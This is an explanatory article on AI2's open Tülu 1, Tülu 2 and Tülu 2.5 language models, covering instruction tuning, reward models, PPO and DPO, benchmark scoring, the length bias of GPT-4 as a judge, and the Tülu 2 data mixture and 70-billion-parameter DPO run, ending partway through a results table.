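# AI2's Tülu 1, Tülu 2 and Tülu 2.5 (2023–2024): open studies of instruction tuning and preference training

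## How a base model is trained to follow instructions, and how the results were scored

Tülu is a series of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and the University of Washington. Every Tülu model starts as a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions instead of answering. The accompanying research papers study the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. AI2 released the weights, data and code so that others could rerun the papers' comparisons.

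The first Tülu paper was partly a response to claims made at the time about other models. By spring 2023 Meta had made the weights of its LLaMA base models available to researchers under a restrictive licence, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and small teams were fine-tuning them cheaply. LMSYS, a research group around UC Berkeley, announced a 13-billion-parameter model in its post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023). The model was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, and training cost around $300. The post's title put the model's quality at "90%*" of ChatGPT's, with the asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

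That percentage came from 80 questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote the questions and graded the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Such a ratio makes the weaker model look closer than it is, because even poor answers earn points. On the same 80 questions, the untuned LLaMA-13B scored 74% of Vicuna's total. LMSYS also noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. In the Tülu 1 paper, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) objected that most experiments behind such claims of parity covered few tasks and relied on model judges. They argued for testing reasoning and factual recall as well.

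*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then presented Tülu 2, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented Tülu 2.5.

| Release | Date | Main base models | Sizes (parameters) | Training method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 | June 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion | Instruction tuning | What does each open instruction dataset teach? |
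| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Llama 2, Code Llama | 7, 13 and 70 billion (Code Llama: 7, 13 and 34) | Instruction tuning, then DPO | Do newer data help, and does DPO work at 70 billion? |
| Tülu 2.5 | June 2024 | Llama 2, Llama 3 | 13 and 8 billion | Instruction tuning, then DPO or PPO | Which part of preference training matters most? |

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training of a base model on example requests paired with good answers. The examples come from many sources in different layouts, so the first step is to convert them to one chat format. Wang and colleagues placed one marker before each user turn, another before each assistant turn, and an end-of-text marker after each answer. The trained model's reply stops when it produces the end-of-text marker.

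The whole conversation then goes into the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, always given the true text so far and not its own guesses. Training lowers the following loss:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant turn and 0 otherwise. If a user asks for the capital of France and the answer is "Paris", only "Paris" and the end-of-text marker add to the loss. The probability of "Paris" still depends on the question, but the model is not trained to write questions. In a longer conversation, every assistant turn adds to the loss, and the model predicts each one from the full history before it.

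The method raises the probability of the stored answer, token by token, but doesn't indicate which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been bad. Excellent answers are also expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

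### Preference pairs, reward models and PPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one marked as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The mark can come from a person, from another language model or from the votes on a public forum. The older way of using such pairs has two stages, and the first is to train a reward model, which gives any single answer a score. Researchers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its output layer, which normally gives next-token probabilities, with a layer that gives one number. The loss is

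$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over the dataset. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so training pushes up the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests. Only the difference between the scores enters it. Adding 100 points to every answer to a given prompt would change nothing.

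In the second stage the policy, which is the model being trained to produce answers, learns to score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model the policy started from. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could drift toward answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, for which high scores are a poor guide to quality.

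Choosing tokens is a series of discrete steps, so the objective has no simple gradient to follow, and the usual remedy is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It runs in a loop:

1. Sample. The policy writes a fresh answer to each prompt in a batch (64 prompts in Tülu 2.5). The prompts need no stored answers.
2. Score. The reward model grades each complete answer. The grade counts at the last token, while every token carries its own share of the KL penalty. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the reward that arrives and this estimate is the token's "advantage".
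3. Update. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. PPO clips the change in each token's probability, at 20% in Tülu 2.5, so that one batch cannot pull the policy far. The loop then starts again with the updated policy.

The formula printed in the Tülu 2.5 paper measures that change against the reference model, whereas standard PPO measures it against the policy that wrote the answers. Both versions are computationally demanding. PPO uses four networks (policy, reference, reward and value), and Ivison and colleagues found that generating the new answers took more than 95% of its training time.

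### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same KL-penalised objective and used a known result: for any reward function $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

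$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the expression into that loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

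The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Computing the loss requires only running two models over stored text, without a separate reward model or sampling.

The following example uses invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Tülu 2. Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2, making it about seven times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, to about a twentieth of its former probability. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.474. The pair also has less effect on the parameters, because its gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which drops from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs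 that the policy still ranks wrongly, with a negative margin, keep a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO controls only the gap between the two answers, so it can make the chosen answer less likely. In the example, the margin and the loss would be the same if the chosen answer had lost 1 and the rejected one 6. The freed probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

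In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum, provided that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the preferences and the data are plentiful. In practice, PPO learns from answers the policy generates during training, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the answers in this dataset came from the reference model or something close to it. The Tülu studies mostly used public preference sets. The most important one, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 other models graded by GPT-4, so the assumption did not strictly hold. It was also unclear in 2023 whether DPO would work on large models, since the original experiments stopped at 6 billion parameters.

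The Tülu 2.5 appendix gives a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO and attributes the choice to earlier work including Tülu 2, but the Tülu 2 appendix gives 0.1. With 0.01, the margin in the example would be 0.05 and the loss 0.668, so the same change in probabilities would lower the loss far less.

### The tests

Ten tests recur across the three papers. The first five are scored against a stored answer or by a program, and the last three by a judge's preference. The two in between, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, are scored automatically by a trained classifier, which can be wrong.

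| Test | What it contains | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Stored answer; % correct |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Stored answer, compared with the last number in the reply; % correct |
| BBH (Big-Bench Hard) | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Stored answer; % correct |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages, with a passage that contains the answer | Word overlap with the stored answer (F1) |
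| HumanEval ("Codex-Eval" in the papers) | 164 Python functions to complete from a description | Program tests; estimated chance that at least one of ten attempts passes |
| ToxiGen | Prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups | Classifier; % toxic, lower is better |
| TruthfulQA | 818 questions that invite common misconceptions | Two classifiers; % both truthful and informative |
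| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended instructions | GPT-4; % of answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003 |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with a follow-up each, in eight categories | GPT-4; grade out of 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors to a website type in | Visitors' votes; a rating |

Automatically computed scores can still be imprecise. To save time, Wang and colleagues tested models on a random sample of 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GSM8K scores in the two later papers also differ in half-point steps, which is consistent with a sample of the same size. A two-point gain on GSM8K alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

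LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the post that introduced MT-Bench, noted that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour the first answer shown, longer answers and its own answers, and that it grades mathematics and reasoning poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with 58 experts and thousands of website users, and found over 80% agreement, about the same as between human experts. That supports using GPT-4 to predict which answer people will like, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

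Win rates also change with the judge. The Tülu 1 and Tülu 2 papers both report a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the first Tülu data mixture, with identical MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval scores. But the same model's AlpacaEval win rate rises from 57.3% in the first paper to 64.5% in the second. Between the two papers, the team changed the evaluation set-up and moved to a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, which probably caused the rise. Tülu 2.5 added AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length. Because of these changes, AlpacaEval figures are safest to compare within one paper.

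Chatbot Arena uses public votes instead of a model judge. In LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names. LMSYS initially turned votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both ratings after each contest by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The launch table rated Vicuna-13B at 1169 and Koala-13B at 1082. On the usual Elo scale, Vicuna would be expected to win 62% of the time with that 87-point gap, the same probability as the margin of 0.5 in the DPO example.

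The match arises because both use the same logistic formula, which a reward model applies to single answers and the Arena applies to whole models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site later replaced running Elo updates with Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to all the votes at once, which gives better statistical estimates and allows confidence intervals. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, 77% of them on conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later examined how much the rankings degrade when votes and pairings violate the Bradley-Terry assumptions.

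These tests provide a check on the parity claim of March 2023. LMSYS's own table of June 2023 compares Vicuna-13B with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Vicuna's Arena rating was 1061 and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 1130, a gap that predicts visitors would prefer Vicuna about 40% of the time. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 6.39 and GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94. On MMLU, they scored 52.1 and 70.0. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25, so Vicuna's gain over guessing was about 60% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

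## June 2023: Tülu 1 compares twelve open instruction datasets

Vicuna's developers trained one model on one dataset, so their results didn't show how much the data had contributed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of twelve public datasets. They used the same training recipe each time, with two passes through the data, and tested every model in the same way. The datasets range from 15,011 to 210,311 examples, and the comparison ranks them as released, without adjusting for size.

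The team also trained on two mixtures. The human mixture combines FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1. The larger mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, whose answers came from AI models. The team called the LLaMA models trained on all seven datasets Tülu, after a hybrid camel. They concatenated the datasets and left more careful weighting to future work. The paper's October 2023 version added Llama 2 models trained on the same mixture, called Tülu 1.1.

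### Where the answers came from

SuperNI and FLAN V2 turn existing academic language-processing datasets into instructions, mostly with very short answers. CoT is a collection of "chain-of-thought" examples, whose answers include the reasoning behind them. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and a crowdsourcing project produced Open Assistant 1.

OpenAI's models generated most of the other datasets. For Self-Instruct, researchers showed GPT-3 some example tasks and had it write new ones with answers. Unnatural Instructions, Alpaca and Code-Alpaca used later models in similar ways, and Baize consists of ChatGPT's conversations with itself. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but replaces the answers with GPT-4's.

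The ShareGPT dataset is named after a website where people posted their conversations with chat systems. LMSYS trained Vicuna on such conversations but did not release its dataset, so Wang and colleagues used a reproduction uploaded by an anonymous user. They split long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, which gave 168,864 examples, and did no further filtering.

The table gives the October version's scores for LLaMA 13B. The average covers all six tests.

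| Training data | Source of answers | Mean answer length (tokens) | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 39 | 4.2 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| CoT | Academic datasets, human reasoning | 53 | 6.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
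| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 3.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 29.8 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 13.7 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 213 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 21.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 24 | 8.4 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
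| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 68 | 15.8 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 21.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat systems | 358 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 42.0 |
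| Human mixture | Four datasets | – | 35.0 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 39.2 |
| Tülu mixture | Seven datasets | – | 56.5 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 45.2 |

### What each dataset changed

Among the single datasets, five different ones had the top score on at least one of the six tests. Chain-of-thought data raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, while ShareGPT had the highest AlpacaEval win rate at 70.5%. The Tülu mixture had the best average, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 14 points below ShareGPT's, even though ShareGPT supplied roughly 70% or more of the mixture's answer tokens, going by the lengths in the paper. The mixture's short academic answers probably made the model's replies shorter.

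The GSM8K test used 200 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The jump from 14.5 to 40.0 is far too large to be chance, but the scores of the CoT model, the human mixture and the Tülu mixture are within four questions of each other, which is too close to rank them.

The averages also depend heavily on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the responses. ShareGPT ranks second in the table only because of its AlpacaEval score. On the other five tests, the Tülu mixture averages 42.9, the human mixture 40.1, CoT alone 39.5 and ShareGPT 36.3, compared with 33.6 for the untuned model.

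Training on some datasets made the base model worse. The most extreme case was SuperNI, which cut the BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5. The BBH test here required step-by-step reasoning, and SuperNI's answers are short and contain little of it. The 7-billion-parameter SuperNI model scored 3.3 with reasoning but 37.4 when asked for the answer directly, so it had kept much of its ability but lost the step-by-step format. This doesn't fully explain the drop, because the 13-billion-parameter model did badly both ways, scoring 9.4 when asked directly.

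Answer format probably also explains much of why conversational data lowered scores on TyDiQA. If the stored answer is one word and the model gives a correct nine-word sentence containing it, recall is perfect but precision is one in nine, so the word-overlap score (F1) is only 0.2. GPT4-Alpaca, whose answers are much longer than the original Alpaca's, scored 23.5 on TyDiQA, compared with 31.1 for the original.

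Training on Self-Instruct lowered all five scores that were also reported for the base model. The dataset's answers came from plain GPT-3, so training on them teaches a model to repeat GPT-3's mistakes. Alpaca was made with a refined version of the same method and a newer model, and training on it gave an MMLU score almost 15 points higher than training on Self-Instruct.

### The base model and the gap to ChatGPT

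Wang and colleagues also held the data fixed and varied the base model. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the Tülu mixture:

| Base model | Tokens in original training | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The models rank by how much text they were pretrained on, although the content of that text also differed. Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters matched the older LLaMA at 13 billion. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu 1.1 averaged 52.9, but it did worse than the original Tülu 13B on one safety test, ToxiGen, where a classifier marked 18.7% of its outputs as toxic, compared with 0.1% for the original.

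Instruction tuning helped large models less. Across the five tests other than AlpacaEval, the mean gain over the untuned LLaMA was 9.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.3 at 13 billion and 1.6 at 65 billion. At the largest size, the GSM8K score rose from 50.0 to 59.0, but the BBH score fell from 58.1 to 54.4. Wang and colleagues concluded that tuning adds little to abilities a strong base model already has, and can make the model forget some of them. The training recipe may also have contributed, because the team halved both the learning rate and the maximum length of the training examples for the 30- and 65-billion-parameter models.

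The benefit of mixing datasets is also uncertain at 65 billion parameters. In the first version of the paper, Tülu 65B averaged 55.7 and the ShareGPT-only model averaged 52.6. In the October version, they averaged 56.7 and 56.3. Most of the change comes from the ShareGPT model's GSM8K score, which rose from 42.0 to 59.0. Sampling error is too small to explain that rise, so something in the training or scoring must have changed.

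ChatGPT averaged 72.3 on the same six tests, and GPT-4 averaged 86.9. Tülu 65B trailed ChatGPT most in programming, scoring 49.4 on HumanEval to ChatGPT's 88.4. It beat ChatGPT on TyDiQA, 56.6 to 51.9, but the untuned LLaMA 65B had already scored 56.8. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI's models had seen test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. The paper's abstract says open models reached 87% of ChatGPT's performance, but that figure uses the best model on each test, and Tülu 65B alone reached 78%. *Tulu 3* (2024) later reported that a 70-billion-parameter successor, built on a newer Llama, outscored a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on AI2's own, different set of tests.

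### GPT-4's preference for long answers

The 7-billion-parameter ShareGPT model and Tülu 65B had similar AlpacaEval win rates, at 62.4% and 61.8%, but scored 9.5 and 59.0 on GSM8K.

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share their prompts, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the answers. Training on GPT-4's answers, which are two and a half times as long, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21.9% to 63.1% but the average of the other five tests by only two points. GPT-4's answers may well be better in ways those tests miss, but the gap between the two gains still needs explaining.

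Wang and colleagues found a likely one by counting the distinct tokens in each model's answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the average count had a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate. They then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens. It overestimated the win rates, but a linear fit to its results explained 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

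These correlations are between whole models, so they don't establish that GPT-4 chose the longer answer in each comparison, or that length caused its choices. A model that writes fuller answers may also write more helpful ones. But the correlations do mean that a team could raise its model's leaderboard rank by making its answers longer, without making the model more capable.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the prompt. A version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

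Their remedy estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the difference between the two models, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh makes the effect level off, since a very long answer gains little from being longer. The term $d_x$ accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

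Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a + d_x$ is −0.4 and greater length adds 0.6. The uncorrected probability of winning is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model's apparent lead disappears.

The correction narrowed the range in the prompting experiment to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Open models that had undergone preference training dropped the most places, which Dubois and colleagues considered consistent with those models having exploited the length bias. The method doesn't remove other stylistic influences, such as a judge's preference for lists, and it can't correct a judge that fails to detect a wrong answer.

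### What people judged acceptable

The Tülu 1 team also had eighteen annotators, all AI2 researchers or University of Washington students, judge answers to 332 instructions without knowing which model had written them. They could use Google to check facts. They decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it did what the request asked, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then said which of two answers was more helpful, and by how much.

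Each comparison set Tülu 65B against ChatGPT, Tülu 7B or a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human mixture. Tülu 65B lost to ChatGPT but beat Tülu 7B, and it did much better than the human-mixture model. That last result supports adding AI-written data, and it does not depend on GPT-4 as the judge. AI2 released the individual acceptability judgments, and AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation*, a page on a Stanford site, catalogues them.

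On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a higher win rate than the 65-billion-parameter human-mixture model, 48.6% to 43.4%, but human annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. The annotators didn't compare these two models directly, so the conflict is between GPT-4's preferences and human judgments of acceptability. These measures can differ because a plain, correct answer can be acceptable and still lose to a fuller one. The larger model also did better on the benchmarks, scoring 60.0 on GSM8K to Tülu 7B's 25.0.

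Human judgments are noisy too. Two annotators judged each of 119 examples, and their agreement was 0.84 for acceptability and 0.72 for preference, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Wang and colleagues warned that this noise might make earlier human studies with few examples unreliable.

### Did the models learn ability or style?

A month before Tülu 1, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learn its style and little else. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of broad ChatGPT data, including ShareGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet MMLU and HumanEval scores did not improve, and LLaMA 13B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20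 to 15.

The imitation models did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that workers without expertise mistook confident, well-organised prose for accuracy, and that GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

The Tülu 1 results are broadly consistent with this when MMLU is run as Gudibande and colleagues ran it, with five solved examples in the prompt. In that version, training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's score from 46.4 to 47.7. With no examples, the score rose from 42.3 to 49.3, but most of that larger gain probably came from familiarity with the answer format, which the examples show to an untuned model. On HumanEval, ShareGPT improved the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the score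 with a single attempt went from 16.2 to 16.1.

The GSM8K results fit the imitation thesis less well. Training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's score from 14.5 to 27.0, a difference of 25 questions and about three standard errors. The 7B model did not improve (10.0 before, 9.5 after). Broad imitation may therefore have brought out some mathematical ability in the larger model, though Gudibande and colleagues did not run this test.

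In both papers, training on data for a narrow task improved performance on that task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect on GSM8K from chain-of-thought data, though people wrote the reasoning in that data. Both papers also conclude that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. They differ mainly in emphasis. Gudibande and colleagues treated targeted imitation as an exception to their argument, while Wang and colleagues made targeted datasets part of their recipe.

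Models that imitated ChatGPT also acquired some of its caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT answers. In the Tülu 1 tests, the classifier marked 2.5% of the ShareGPT 13B model's ToxiGen outputs as toxic, compared with 76.9% for the model trained on the human mixture. Human-written data could also produce a low score, since the model trained on Open Assistant 1 alone scored 5.2%. The measure is a doubtful guide to overall safety, because ChatGPT scored 27.7%.

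The three datasets of AI-written answers, mostly written by OpenAI's models, supplied almost half the examples in the Tülu mixture and, by the paper's figures, at least 80% of the answer tokens. Other researchers could download that text and repeat the fine-tuning, but they could not examine the models that had produced it. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that this lack of access makes some scientific questions hard to answer with imitation models. They also raised the unsettled legal question of whether open projects should build on a company's outputs in this way.

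## November 2023: Tülu 2 applies DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model

Before Tülu 2, the best evidence that DPO worked outside its original experiments came from Zephyr-Beta, a small model that Hugging Face released in October 2023. It has 7 billion parameters and starts from the Mistral 7B base model. Nobody had released a large model trained with DPO. Nathan Lambert, one of the Tülu 2 researchers, wrote in *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter shortly after Tülu 2's release, that he had heard of no commercial model trained with DPO and knew of at least one company that had tried the method and decided against it. Many experts also suspected that learning the reward and the policy in a single step would cause trouble at scale.

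Ivison and colleagues first rebuilt the instruction data. They then applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### The V2 data mixture

The new mixture, V2, has 326,154 examples, a third fewer than the 490,445 in the first mixture (V1).

| Dataset | Examples | Change from V1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 114,046 | Kept, in longer blocks |
| FLAN V2 | 50,000 | Cut |
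| CoT | 50,000 | Cut |
| WizardLM Evol-Instruct | 30,000 | New: AI-written data of increasing complexity |
| Open-Orca | 30,000 | New: FLAN questions with GPT-4's explanations |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | Kept |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 20,000 | Cut |
| Open Assistant 1 | 7,708 | Cut to the best-rated path through each conversation |
| Science literature | 7,544 | New: tasks such as summarising papers and checking claims |
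| LIMA | 1,030 | New: a small, carefully curated set |
| Hardcoded | 140 | New: answers about the model's name and developers |
| Dolly | 0 | Removed after poor results in Tülu 1 |

A filter then removed about 4,300 examples that mentioned other AI systems, since these could contradict the hardcoded answers. The five datasets of AI-written answers supply about 65% of V2, compared with almost half of V1.

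The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The old limit would have truncated 63,900 V2 examples, about one in five, while the new limit truncated only 20. Longer blocks also reduced the number of ShareGPT examples from 168,864 to 114,046, probably without much loss of text. This reduction accounts for a third of the mixture's shrinkage.

Ivison and colleagues reported that V2 improved the average score by 13% (6.4 points) at 7 billion parameters and 1% (0.9 points) at 70 billion. The table separates the five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding (MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA and HumanEval) from the other three.

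| Size and mixture | Mean of five tests | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, V1 | 43.4 | 64.5 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 7B, V2 | 43.2 | 73.9 | 7.0 | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| 13B, V1 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| 13B, V2 | 50.6 | 78.9 | 1.7 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| 70B, V1 | 66.3 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 71.5 |
| 70B, V2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 0.5 | 62.2 | 72.4 |

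V2 made no difference on average across the five tests at any size. HumanEval scores rose at all three sizes, but GSM8K and TyDiQA scores fell at all three. At 13 billion parameters, GSM8K dropped from 53.0 to 46.0 and TyDiQA from 58.8 to 53.2. Ivison and colleagues attributed the GSM8K loss to the cut in chain-of-thought data, which includes GSM8K's training problems.

ToxiGen alone contributes about 4.1 of the 6.4 points gained at 7 billion parameters. It could add nothing at 70 billion, where the V1 model already scored a perfect 0.0. The 7B TruthfulQA score is uncertain because the paper's comparison of mixtures gives 50.2 for the V2 model, but its later tables give 40.8. The later figure may be a copying error, since it is also the V1 model's score.

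Both points affect the evidence for the paper's suggestion that data quality matters less for larger models. Without ToxiGen, the gains from V2 are 2.5, 3.0 and 1.1 points for the smallest, middle and largest models. If the lower TruthfulQA score is correct, the smallest model's gain falls to 1.2 points and the trend mostly disappears.

### The 70B run

The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. The team used a filtered version that keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. They made three passes through these pairs in batches of 32, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and this one was a twentieth of the rate used to instruction-tune the same model. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO needed such a low rate to be stable. The 70B run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips.

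Lambert wrote in his Interconnects post that the first 70B run worked with the copied settings, and that this had never happened before in his career. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 5 points in the first pass and 4 in the second, then barely moved in the third. The team kept the third pass "for mostly vibes reasons". There was only one such run, so it is strong evidence that DPO can work at this size but weak evidence about which settings matter.

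| Test | 7B | 7B with DPO | 13B | 13B with DPO | 70B | 70B with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.4 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 | 34.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| BBH | 48.5 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 68.4 | 66.0 |
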